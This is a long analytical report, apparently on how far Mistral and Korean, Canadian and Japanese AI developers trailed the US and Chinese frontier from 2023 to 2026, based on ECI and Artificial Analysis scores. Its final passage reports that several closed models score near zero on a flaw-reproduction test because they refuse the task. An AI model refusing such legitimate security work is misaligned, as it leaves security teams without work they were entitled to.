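Among models with an ECI score, Mistral's best was ahead of every Chinese model for part of this period. In September 2023 Alibaba's Qwen-14B was slightly ahead of Mistral 7B, and in November the start-up 01.AI raised the Chinese record to 117.0 with Yi-34B. Mixtral then scored one point higher. Mistral Large widened the lead to four points, and Mistral stayed ahead until 7 May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 scored 124.6. Mistral regained the lead with Mistral Large 2 on 24 July and lost it to Qwen2.5-72B on 19 September.

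Altogether Mistral led for almost seven months. The first weeks of the lead are uncertain, because Epoch AI treats a one-point difference as a tie, and Epoch AI's *Mistral Large*, which uses a later version of the index, gives Mixtral a score of only 113. Epoch AI also lists Qwen1.5-72B, which Alibaba released in February 2024, without an ECI score. If that model was much better than Yi-34B, Mistral's lead that spring was smaller than it appears.

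The published date for China reaching GPT-4, May 2024, has the same weakness. It refers to DeepSeek-V2, which was within a point of GPT-4 in the older data but is 1.6 points below it in the September 2026 data. In the newer data, the first Chinese model within a point of GPT-4 is Qwen2-72B, released on 7 June 2024. If reaching GPT-4 means scoring above it, Mistral did so eight weeks before any Chinese developer in the data.

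From Mixtral's release to the end of August 2024, the average lag was about 9.5 months for China and 11 for Mistral, counting back no further than GPT-4. China's figure is lower mainly because Qwen2-72B came close to GPT-4 almost seven weeks before Mistral Large 2 did. One French company had therefore roughly kept pace with China's entire industry.

### A slow frontier and a known recipe

The frontier advanced slowly in this period, which gave other developers time to catch up. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the top score rose by only 3.8 points, or 3 a year. Epoch AI's average of 6 points a year for models without reasoning runs to February 2025 and overstates the pace of these first 15 months. Mistral gained 15.7 points in the ten months between Mistral 7B and Mistral Large 2. If the frontier had advanced at its later pace of 14 points a year, it would have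 reached about 145 by July 2024, and Mistral Large 2 would have been almost 18 points behind instead of 2.5.

The second reason is that the main route to a better model was public, so researchers with the right experience mostly needed computing power. OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022 had published research showing that a model's errors fall predictably as developers add parameters, data and computation in pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. DeepMind's paper also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. One of Mistral's founders had co-written that paper, and the other two had worked on Meta's first Llama model, whose design Meta had published. Cohere's chief executive had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind all these models.

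Epoch AI's estimates of training computation fit this account. Mixtral took about 8 × 10^23 operations, a twenty-seventh of GPT-4's total, although this figure is speculative. Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10^25, about half of GPT-4's total. Mistral Large 2, which passed GPT-4 16 months after its release, took 2.1 × 10^25, about the same as GPT-4. Qwen2-72B came within a point of GPT-4 with a seventh as much computation, so using more computation was not the only way to approach GPT-4's level. But anyone who could pay for a training run of GPT-4's size and knew the published research had a good chance of matching it.

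### MMLU and the belief that Europe was catching up

By early 2024 many people thought Europe had nearly caught up. Verdict (2024) reported as fact that Mistral Large was the second-ranked model available to developers worldwide, behind only GPT-4. Willison was slightly less enthusiastic, writing in *Mistral Large* that the model scored well, "though not quite as well as GPT-4".

The most prominent evidence came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law and medicine. Mistral Large scored 81.2%, second to GPT-4, according to Prompt Engineering Guide's *Mistral Large*. OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4, and a gap of about five points looks like near parity.

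MMLU was by then a poor test for telling strong models apart. The best score in Epoch AI's collection is still only 88%, less than two points above what OpenAI reported in March 2023. A test is saturated when the best models have so little room left that their scores bunch together whatever their real differences. Some of MMLU's questions are also faulty, which puts a perfect score out of reach. Epoch AI's results for four models of the period show the effect next to two harder tests, one of competition mathematics and one of graduate-level science:

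| Model | MMLU | MATH Level 5 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | 80% | 40% | 42% |
| Claude 2 (July 2023) | 79% | 12% | 35% |
| Mixtral 8x7B (December 2023) | 71% | 10% | 31% |
| Mistral Large (February 2024) | 69% | 24% | 39% |

GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 are one point apart on MMLU, but GPT-4 Turbo solved more than three times as many of the mathematics problems. Mistral Large comes last on MMLU and second on both of the other tests. Its MMLU score of 69% is 12 points below the figure that circulated at its launch. Our World in Data's *Highest MMLU score achieved by an AI model, by country of origin* (2026) notes that only some models are given example questions before they answer, which may account for part of the difference. Either way, the choice of set-up changed Mistral Large's score by more than twice its supposed gap with GPT-4.

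The enthusiasm of February 2024 therefore rested largely on a test that hid differences between models, and on measuring the gap in points rather than months. GPT-4 had been above Mistral Large's 81.2% on MMLU since the day it came out, so Mistral Large was 11.5 months behind on that test, as it was on the ECI. Mistral Large did come within a point of OpenAI's revised GPT-4 of June 2023, which scores 121.9 on the ECI, more than four points below the March original.

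In July 2024, by contrast, MMLU overstated Europe's lag. Mistral reported a score of 84.0% for Mistral Large 2, still short of GPT-4's 86.4%. By that measure Europe was 16.4 months behind, compared with 2.4 months on the ECI. On a saturated test, a difference of two points can change the measured lag by about a year.

Saturation cannot explain the ECI result, because the ECI draws on many harder tests. By the summer of 2024 there was good reason to think that Europe had come close. Mistral was not the only developer to come close, though. Stanford HAI puts the best closed model only 0.5% ahead of the best open-weight one in August 2024. On the ECI, the leading open-weight model was Llama 3.1 405B, an American model released the day before Mistral Large 2, and it scored 1.5 points higher than Mistral's model.

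## September 2024 to December 2025: reasoning models and a wider gap

On 11 September 2024 Mistral's best model was 2.5 points behind the frontier on the ECI. The next day OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, and the gap grew to 9.1 points, although Mistral was still four months behind. China had a comparable model in January 2025, Korea in March, Europe in June and Canada in August. Japan had no comparable home-grown model by the end of 2025. From September 2024 to December 2025 China's lag averaged less than four months and Europe's about nine.

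### What OpenAI changed with o1

Earlier models got most of their ability from pretraining. Developers then tuned them on sample answers and human ratings, mainly to make them follow instructions. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes two changes in o1. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes whatever led to a good result more likely. The model also writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its score on AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, rose steadily as OpenAI used more computation for this training, and as o1 used more to reason about each question.

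| Test, one attempt per question | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

Scores on MMLU, the test behind much of the optimism about Europe in early 2024, barely reflected the change. More computation at answer time raised the AIME score further, to 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers and to 93% when a scoring program ranked 1,000 answers.

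OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1 and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Other developers therefore had to work out the method themselves and could not train their models on o1's full reasoning.

Mistral later published a detailed account of its own version in *Magistral* (2025). It used only problems that a program can check, such as mathematics with a definite answer and coding tasks with tests. The model writes a group of solutions to each problem. A solution in the wrong format earns nothing, one in the right format earns 0.1, and a correct one earns another 0.9. Small adjustments discourage excessive length and reward reasoning in the user's own language. The training signal is:

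advantage of a solution = its reward − the average reward of its group

Suppose the model writes eight solutions in the right format and two of them are correct. The average reward is 0.325, so each correct solution has an advantage of 0.675 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.225. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so Mistral discarded such groups.

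Problems therefore have to be hard enough for the model to fail sometimes but not always. Mistral started with 699,000 mathematics problems and kept 38,000. It had Mistral Large 2 attempt each problem 16 times and dropped those the model never solved or solved too easily. It then trained a stronger model on the rest and used that model to filter the whole collection again, because filtering with Mistral Large 2 alone would have removed many hard problems as unsolvable. A developer with a weak starting model is at a disadvantage because it cannot easily tell difficult problems from faulty ones.

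### A faster frontier

After September 2024, the frontier rose by an average of 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The rise began with o1-mini, which scored 6.6 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the full o1, which added another 6 points in December. Together, they raised the record by more than three times as much as all the models of the previous 15 months.

It is less certain that reasoning alone caused the speed-up. Epoch AI's earlier analysis dated the change to April 2024, five months before o1, and put the acceleration at 90%. It also cited a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in METR's time-horizon measure, which tracks the length of tasks models can complete. Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models, but o1 came too late to explain the April change.

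GPT-4.5's score is stronger evidence that developers needed the new method to keep up. OpenAI released this very large model without reasoning in February 2025. Epoch AI scored it at 137.6, the highest of any non-reasoning model to that date but five points below o1, which had come out ten weeks earlier.

A follower that kept improving at the old pace would have lost eight points a year to the new frontier. Once both were on steady trends, its lag would have grown as well:

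growth in lag per year = 12 × (1 − follower's pace / frontier's pace) = 12 × (1 − 6/14) ≈ 7 months

### The first comparable model in each place

The table shows how many months passed between o1-preview and each place's first comparable reasoning model. A model counts as comparable if it matched or beat o1-preview on at least one demanding test or, for Canada, if it beat later reasoning models in the developer's own comparisons.

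| Place | Model | Release | Months after o1-preview | Months after DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 | – |
| Korea | EXAONE Deep | 18 March 2025 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| Europe | Magistral Medium | 10 June 2025 | 8.9 | 4.6 |
| Canada | Command A Reasoning | 21 August 2025 | 11.3 | 7.0 |
| Japan | None by 31 December 2025 | – | More than 15.6 | More than 11.3 |

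These waits differ from lags, because some of the models were better than o1-preview when they came out. R1, for example, scored four points higher on the ECI. DeepSeek had let users try a preview of R1 in November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview.

In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1's weights and a description of its training, and *Magistral* credits that work with giving other developers crucial insights. Every developer could read the description, so unequal access to the basic method cannot explain the five months between the Korean and Canadian models.

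The Chinese laboratories also kept up afterwards. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) put their lag behind the American leaders at less than three months, down from more than a year. The ECI gives a similar result, with a Chinese lag of 1.9 months on the daily rule when DeepSeek updated R1 on 28 May 2025.

LG trained EXAONE Deep in three stages, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1. It first trained the model to imitate 1.6 million examples, then used 20,000 comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally used 10,000 examples for reinforcement learning. LG did not publish the data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it came from other companies' models. LG reported that the largest version, with 32 billion parameters, scored about 72% on AIME 2024 and 66% on GPQA Diamond. That put it well ahead of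 o1-preview in mathematics but behind it in science.

Mistral trained Magistral Medium from Mistral Medium 3 by reinforcement learning alone, without distillation from another reasoning model. This raised the model's AIME score by nearly 50 percentage points, to about 74%. Mistral's paper also reports that distillation followed by reinforcement learning can bring a model level with R1. Mistral could probably have had a competitive model sooner that way, but it would have learned less about reinforcement learning.

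Magistral Small scored 134.2 on the ECI, 1.6 points below o1-preview and one point below Mistral Medium 3, so it did not raise the European record. Because the larger Magistral model has no ECI score, the index may miss some of Europe's progress that summer.

In March 2025, the Canadian company Cohere released Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model without reasoning that companies could run on two graphics processors. Cohere said it matched or beat GPT-4o at business tasks. If the two models were equal in general ability, Canada trailed by six to nine months, depending on which version of GPT-4o is used for the comparison. Cohere added reasoning in August and reported that the new model beat R1 and Magistral Medium on several tests of work with documents and software tools. Neither Cohere model has an ECI score, so the evidence for their general ability is weak.

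Japanese developers were still scaling up pretraining. Preferred Networks released PLaMo-100B in October 2024, and LLM-jp followed in December with a model of 172 billion parameters, trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens. Training it took 2.2 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula, a tenth of the estimate for GPT-4. LLM-jp reported that the model beat GPT-3.5 on Japanese tests. If it still scored below GPT-4 on those tests, it was 21 months behind the frontier.

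Japan got reasoning models quickly by adapting foreign ones. The internet company CyberAgent released a Japanese version of a DeepSeek model a week after DeepSeek released R1, and the start-up ELYZA later tuned one of Alibaba's models.

### Tenth place in July 2025

The Korean company Upstage released the 31-billion-parameter Solar Pro 2 on 10 July 2025. Five days later LG released EXAONE 4.0, a model of similar size that can answer with or without extended reasoning. EXAONE 4.0 ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis Index that month. The Asia Business Daily reported that Solar Pro 2 ranked 12th with 58 points, ahead of GPT-4.1 with 53. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q2 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) credited Solar Pro 2 with bringing South Korea to the frontier for the first time.

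The word "frontier" was generous. Grok 4, from the American company xAI, led the index with 73 points, and the updated R1 had 68. On the same version of the index, o1 had scored 62 and the original R1 60. Solar Pro 2 scored below both o1 and the original R1, so on its release day it was at least 6.7 months behind the frontier and 5.6 months behind China. EXAONE 4.0 was about level with o1, so it trailed the frontier by between five and seven months. These are still good results for models of their size.

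A developer could rank in the top ten and still be most of a year behind the frontier, because only a few companies were near the top. On 15 July 2025, Mistral ranked eighth among developers by the ECI score of their best model, with a lag of ten months. Among individual models, o1 still ranked ninth almost seven months after its release.

The Korean results also depended on the tests. Version 2 of the index consisted largely of examination questions in mathematics, science and programming, similar to the problems developers use for reinforcement learning. Version 3 added tests of instruction following, reading long documents and using software tools. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q3 2025* (2025) gives Grok 4 a score of 65 on version 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60, which are eight and ten points lower than on version 2. Solar Pro 2 lost 20 points. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Inference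 AI Model Listed on Global Benchmark* reports its score as 38 on 30 December, in a list that almost certainly uses version 3.

The best Korean model on that list, a 12.7-billion-parameter model from Motif Technologies, scored 45 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose final version dated from June, scored 15 points higher. On this index, Korea's lag at the end of 2025 was therefore at least seven months, and probably much more.

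### Korea's national project and its 95% target

In June 2025, the Korean government launched a national foundation-model project with the goal of reaching at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers adapt to many uses. In August the government chose five teams to compete, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI, the AI arm of a games company. It planned to evaluate them about every six months and eliminate the weakest until two remained. According to Artificial Analysis' *State of AI*, the successful teams receive public money and guaranteed access to large numbers of AI processors. The teams presented their first models on 30 December 2025, and the eliminations began in January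 2026.

Korea's 95% target is easy to understand, but it does not correspond to a fixed number of months because the result depends on the test. GPT-4o and o1-preview came out four months apart. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4o would have met the target on MMLU, where it achieved 95% of o1-preview's score, but not on GPQA Diamond (69%) or AIME (21%).

Percentages work even less well on a scale without a natural zero. On the ECI, 95% of GPT-5's score is 142.5, which o1 had reached nearly eight months before GPT-5. If Epoch AI had instead fixed its two reference scores at 100 and 200, 95% of GPT-5's score would correspond to 148 on the present scale, which no model had reached before GPT-5.

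Even on a single index from 0 to 100, the lag in months that a percentage target allows depends on how fast the frontier is moving. At the end of 2025 the frontier score on the Artificial Analysis Index was 73, so a model at 95% would have been 3.65 points behind. The frontier had gained five points in the 3.4 months between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. At that pace, the target allowed a lag of about two and a half months, which is shorter than China's average lag on the ECI. GPT-5 scored 68, or 93% of the frontier, so a Korean team that released a model equal to it in December would have missed the target. If the frontier had moved half as fast, the same target would have allowed a lag of five months.

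The Korean models on the December list were far from either figure. Naver's had 60% of the leaders' score, LG's 59% and Upstage's 52%. All three were small, and the much larger models the teams were building for the project were not yet on the list.

### RAND's estimate for Europe

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts European models 6 to 12 months behind the American and Chinese leaders. This is one of the few published estimates expressed in months. RAND Europe, a policy research institute, published the study in December 2025 with the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels.

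The study supports the estimate with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Magistral Medium, which it describes as Mistral's most advanced model, scored 75.3%, against 85.1% for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 and 88% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. These scores show the gap in points but include no dates. For the range in months, the study cites Artificial Analysis' web page for Magistral Medium and shows no calculation.

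The range is plausible for the day Magistral Medium came out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored about 76% on MMLU-Pro in June 2024, according to the leaderboard of the test's creators, so Magistral Medium was 11.7 months behind on that test. Its AIME score of about 74% was just short of o1's, which gives a lag of 5.7 months. The MMLU-Pro lag is approximate because testers get slightly different scores for the same model. Even so, the two lags are close to the ends of the published range, and the smaller lag on AIME, a mathematics test, fits Mistral's training, which had concentrated on mathematics and code.

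A single range for Europe's lag behind both the United States and China is harder to defend. Negele and colleagues also cite an estimate that China trailed the United States by 3 to 6 months. If Europe was 6 to 12 months behind the United States, it should have been roughly 0 to 9 months behind China.

The data were also old for such a fast-moving subject. The study uses material gathered between July and November 2025, but its Magistral Medium scores are for the June version, and Mistral released an improved one in September. By 3 December, when the study's web sources were last consulted, the June model was 11.5 months behind on AIME and 17.4 months behind on MMLU-Pro. The study reappeared in May 2026 with the same figures, although the model was by then eleven months old, so it is best read as an estimate for mid-2025.

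### Mistral Large 3 and the end of 2025

Mistral released Mistral Large 3 on 2 December 2025. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 675 billion parameters, about 41 billion of them active at a time, and Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia processors. Anyone may download the weights and use them commercially. It had no reasoning mode at launch, although nearly every major laboratory had adopted reasoning by then, according to Artificial Analysis. It initially ranked second on the Chatbot Arena among open-weight models without reasoning and sixth among all open-weight models.

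It has no ECI score, so its lag can only be estimated. A cautious range assumes that it was at least as good as Mistral Medium 3, which scored 135.3, and no better than Mistral Medium 3.5, which scored 142.5 in April 2026. That puts it 8.1 to 14.7 months behind the frontier and 4.3 to 10.4 months behind China. Mistral's launch charts showed broadly similar results for it and two Chinese models from the summer of 2025, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2. If it was level with Kimi K2, which scored 140.6, it was 11.5 months behind the frontier and 6.2 months behind China.

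The table applies the daily rule to the best European model on each date. The lags are this report's own calculations from Epoch AI's scores of September 2026.

| Date | Best European model | ECI | Points behind frontier | Months behind frontier | Months behind China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | Mistral Large 2 (July) | 127.5 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 18 November 2024 | Mistral Large 2 (November) | 128.8 | 7.9 | 5.0 | 0 |
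| 7 May 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | 135.3 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| 1 December 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | 135.3 | 17.7 | 14.6 | 10.3 |
| 2 December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 (assumed equal to Kimi K2) | 140.6 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 6.2 |

Measured on each model's release day, Europe's lag rose from 5.0 months for the November version of Mistral Large 2 to 7.8 for Mistral Medium 3 and about 11.5 for Mistral Large 3. The first figure is sensitive to small changes in score. If Mistral Large 2 had scored a quarter of a point more, it would have counted as equal to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its lag would have been 2.2 months. But that would make the rise steeper, and even the lowest estimate for Mistral Large 3 is above the lag of Mistral Medium 3.

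Averaged over all days, Europe's lag was about nine months from September 2024 to December 2025, or eight if Magistral Medium was as good as o1. The average from Mixtral's release to August 2024 was 11 months, so by this measure the lag did not grow. The earlier average was high because Mistral took a long time to pass GPT-4.

Europe fell behind China in this period. China's average lag behind the frontier shrank from about 9.5 months in the earlier period to 3.7, measured by the same rule. Mistral had roughly kept pace with the Chinese developers until the autumn of 2024, but a year later it was about half a year behind them. Europe's score gap with the frontier also grew, from 2.5 points at the end of August 2024 to about 12.5 on the day Mistral Large 3 came out. Nine days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, which widened the gap by another two points.

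## January to December 2026: Korea moves ahead of Europe and Canada

The lead among the middle powers alternated between Korea and Europe during 2026. Korea's LG had the best model at the start of the year, and Europe's Mistral took the lead in April. Upstage regained it for Korea at the end of May, and Mistral took it back in October. In August, a model from another Korean company, Motif Technologies, trailed the frontier by about six to eight months, the shortest lag of the year. By December, Korea and Europe were both roughly nine to twelve months behind. Canada's best model was at least 20 months behind, and Japan still had no home-grown model near the others.

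### Mistral's 17.8 months

A trend-line estimate from early 2026, based on ECI scores, put Mistral's lag at 4.6 months in July 2024 and 17.8 months in February 2026. That is almost a fourfold increase, but it compares the lowest and highest values in Mistral's record. The low came just after Mistral released Mistral Large 2, and the high came after a long stretch without a newly scored model.

The February estimate was almost certainly based on Mistral Medium 3 as Mistral's best model. If the trend line starts in April 2024, the model was 7.8 months behind it when it came out on 7 May 2025. Another 9.8 months had passed by the end of February, and the total of 17.6 months matches the February figure. More than half of the lag was time that had passed since the model's release.

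Mistral had released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, but that model has no ECI score. The lag at the end of February was about 13.6 months if the model was as good as the Chinese model Kimi K2, or about 12 months if it was as good as Mistral's next flagship. The missing score could therefore have added four to five and a half months to the measured lag.

Mistral Large 3 may not have raised the European record. In a post from March 2026 that OKX republished, Artificial Analysis gave it 23 points on its index, against 27 for Magistral Medium 1.2, a reasoning model that Mistral had updated in September 2025. Neither model has an ECI score, so the ECI was probably missing at least one European model better than Mistral Medium 3, though not necessarily Mistral Large 3.

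By the same estimate, Meta was 19.5 months behind in February 2026, further than Mistral, although Meta has far more money and computing power. Meta's trouble did not slow the American frontier, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept releasing better models. Europe had no second developer at Mistral's level, so every delay at Mistral lengthened the European lag by the same amount.

The wait ended in April 2026 with Mistral Medium 3.5, which ChangeRadar's *Mistral* (2026) lists as version 26.04. It scored 142.5 on the ECI. By the daily rule, the frontier had passed that level around the end of March 2025, and the best Chinese model passed it in late July 2025. On release day, Europe was 12 to 13 months behind the frontier and eight to nine months behind China, depending on the exact date in April. The release-day lag had grown three times in a row since November 2024, when it was 5.0 months.

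### Three flagships within a few points

The ECI has no scores for Korea, Canada or Japan, so the rest of the year's record comes from the Artificial Analysis Index. Artificial Analysis changed its tests repeatedly in 2026, so scores in different rows of this table are not comparable.

| Date | Version | Korea | Europe | Canada | Leading American model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 4.0 | K-EXAONE, 32 | Mistral Small 4, 27 | – | GPT-5.2, 51 |
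| Early June | 4.0 | Solar preview, above 40 | Mistral Medium 3.5, 39.2 | Command A+, 37.2 | Claude Opus 4.8, 61.4 |
| August | 4.1.1 | Motif 3, 47 | – | – | An Anthropic model, 63 |
| October | 4.3.2 | – | Mistral Large 4 preview, 38 | – | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |
| November and December | 5.0.1 and 5.0.2 | Solar Pro 4, 14 | Mistral Large 4, 26 | – | Claude Fable 5.2, 66 |

*A dash means that no score on that version was available for the comparison.*

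Korea's lead began in the winter with K-EXAONE, a large model that LG built for the national project. It scored 32 points, five more than Mistral's best score in March but 19 fewer than GPT-5.2, which led when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of its index in January.

Mistral Medium 3.5 put Europe ahead for a few weeks. On 30 May Upstage's chief executive, Sung Kim, announced that an unfinished version of the company's next Solar model had passed 40 points, a level that only American and Chinese models had reached before. aiscroll's *South Korea Breaks Into US-China AI Top Tier* compared the result with 39.2 for Mistral Medium 3.5 and 37.2 for Cohere's Command A+. Kim also set targets of more than 50 points during the summer and 60 by the end of the year.

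These three models scored close together and far below the top. Claude Opus 4.8 was more than 20 points ahead of Mistral Medium 3.5 and Command A+. Mistral Medium 3.5 also has an ECI score, which allows a rough estimate of how far behind the others were. The frontier had passed that score 14 months before Kim's announcement, and the best Chinese model had passed it about ten months before. If the two indexes rank models in much the same order, Upstage's preview was slightly less than 14 months behind the frontier and Command A+ slightly more. The order of the three places therefore mattered much less than their shared lag of more than a year.

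China was much closer to the frontier. In MEO Advisors' copy of the index from 7 June, Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max had 56.6 points, almost the same as GPT-5.4, which had 56.8 and which OpenAI had released three months earlier. Three other Chinese companies, MiniMax, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, had models above 50.

### Motif 3 in August

Motif was the last team to enter the national project. It joined LG, SK Telecom and Upstage for the second round, after the government eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI in January. The science ministry asked Artificial Analysis to test the four teams' models for that round. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* (서, 2026) reported the results on 13 August. On version 4.1.1, Motif 3 scored 47, Upstage's Solar Open 2 37, SK Telecom's A.X K2 35 and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 31. LG had won the benchmark part of the first round.

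Upstage soon had a better score with another model, Solar Pro 4, which stood at 42 by 26 August. That was well short of the 50 points Kim had hoped for that summer. The comparison is slightly unfair to Upstage, because version 4.1 of the index was harder than the version in use when Kim set the target.

Motif 3 was at least 5.3 months behind the first American model to reach 47 on the same version. yaroslavvb identified GPT-5.4 as the earliest closed model to match the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on version 4.1. The frontier had therefore passed 47 by 5 March 2026 at the latest, 161 days before 13 August.

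The true figure is probably higher, because earlier American models may have reached 47 too. Scores for two models on both versions help to narrow it down:

- GPT-5.3 Codex had 53.6 points on the June version but less than 51 on version 4.1, a loss of at least 2.6.
- GPT-5.4 had 56.8 points on the June version and at least 51 on version 4.1, allowing for rounding, a loss of at most about 6.

If other models from those months lost between 2.6 and 6 points, GPT-5.3 Codex scored at least 47 on version 4.1 and GPT-5.2 scored between 45 and 48. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026 and GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, so the lag is 6.2 months counting from the first release or 8.0 months counting from the second. The update to version 4.1.1 also raised some scores. GLM-5.2 went from 51 to 53, and a similar rise would have helped GPT-5.2 reach the required score. This report's best estimate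 is a lag of six to eight months, with eight somewhat more likely than six.

Korea's lag behind China was shorter. In yaroslavvb's data, the leading open-weight models of 2026, which were Chinese, reached each level two to three and a half months after the first closed model. Subtracting that from Motif 3's lag puts it about three to six months behind China.

Either figure is a large improvement on Upstage's preview, which was almost 14 months behind the frontier in May. Korea was about this far behind in July 2025, though on an easier kind of test. The improvement came from a single model, Motif 3. Solar Pro 4 scored five points lower, and the other two teams' models scored at least twelve points lower.

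### What "third place" measured

On 26 August Artificial Analysis said on X that South Korea had again taken a clear third place in AI, behind the United States and China. Kim (2026), in *AAII*, reported that Motif 3 and Solar Pro 4 were the two highest-scoring models from outside those two countries. Artificial Analysis credited Korean talent, public investment and the incentives of the national project. It also noted that the telecommunications company KT and the start-up Trillion Labs were building their own model families.

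Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?*, whose title uses the Korean abbreviation for the project, interpreted the ranking as a measure of the number of competitive developers. Four Korean companies had models above 30 points, and having several such developers should eventually make Korea's lag vary less than Europe's.

Third place still left Korea far behind the leaders. The best American model in Money Today's comparison scored 63 points, 16 more than Motif 3. The gap with China was just as important, though harder to see in the announcement. On 17 August Willison (2026) noted that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52, and that GLM-5.2 and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro had each scored one point more. Motif 3 has 314 billion parameters and uses 13 billion at a time. Alibaba's model scored five points more with only 27 billion parameters in total, which makes it small enough for a company to run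 on modest equipment.

Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential adviser on AI, went further than Artificial Analysis and said that Korea had overtaken the United States to rank second in open-weight models. This was a fair reading of the August scores, but the ranking reflected American companies' practice of keeping most of their best models closed as much as it reflected Korean progress. American companies could change the order at any time by publishing stronger weights, as Amazon did in December.

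Motif lost its place in the national project after the second round, in which the index counted for only 25 of 100 points. By October the remaining teams were LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, which all had lower index scores than Motif.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral released a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October, after training the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time, while Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion and uses 41 billion. Training took around two months, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). Mistral had raised €3 billion a month before the preview.

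The preview scored 38 on version 4.3.2 of the index, one point below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and level with GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models. It came 64th of 225 entries, though models often have several entries with different amounts of reasoning. Downing (2026), in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported that the preview was the best model from outside the United States and China. It trailed open models from the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

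Moonshot's result gives a minimum for Mistral Large 4's lag. Moonshot's leading open model at that point was Kimi K3, released in mid-July, which scored below GPT-5.4 Pro on the ECI. If Mistral Large 4 was weaker than Kimi K3 in general ability, the frontier had passed its level by 5 March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. Mistral Large 4 would then have been at least 7.1 months behind the frontier and 2.7 months behind China on the day of the preview.

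The maximum lag is less certain. If the October ranking included Motif 3, Mistral Large 4 was better than Motif 3, and the frontier did not reach its level before about December 2025, when GPT-5.2 came out, so the lag was at most 9.8 months. If the ranking left Motif 3 out, Mistral Large 4 may have been weaker and the lag longer. The ranking more likely included Motif 3, in which case Europe was seven to ten months behind the frontier and about three to eight months behind China. Mistral Large 4 was the company's first flagship since 2024 to have a shorter lag than its predecessor, although the earlier figures use the ECI and this one combines two indexes.

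Mistral kept training the model by reinforcement learning for another three weeks and published the weights on 29 October. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work on a computer's command line, its score rose from 28% to 41%. Mistral promoted the finished model as the best open-weight model for coding, and the evidence for that is fairly good:

| Test | Mistral Large 4 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
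|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 41% | 40% | 21% | 31% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 19.7% | 17.8% | 17.3% | 19.3% |
| Share of blind comparisons won by Mistral Large 4 | – | 64% | 64% | 56% |

*Figures from Mistral's release announcement. Artificial Analysis, the software company Cognition and the data company Surge ran the tests, in that order.*

The leads over the nearest rival on the first two tests are too small to mean much, but together the results put Mistral level with the best Chinese open-weight models in coding, so Europe's lag behind them in this field was close to zero. Mistral still trailed the frontier. It reported that graders in the same blind comparisons preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Mistral Large 4 in 78% of cases.

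Mistral also advertised a score of 82%, the highest of any model, on a test in which a model must reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that several leading closed models score near zero on this test because they refuse the task. The result is useful to a security team that needs a model that will do this work, but it is not evidence that Mistral was ahead of the frontier. The finished model scored 51% on Artificial Analysis' full cybersecurity index, behind Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57%.

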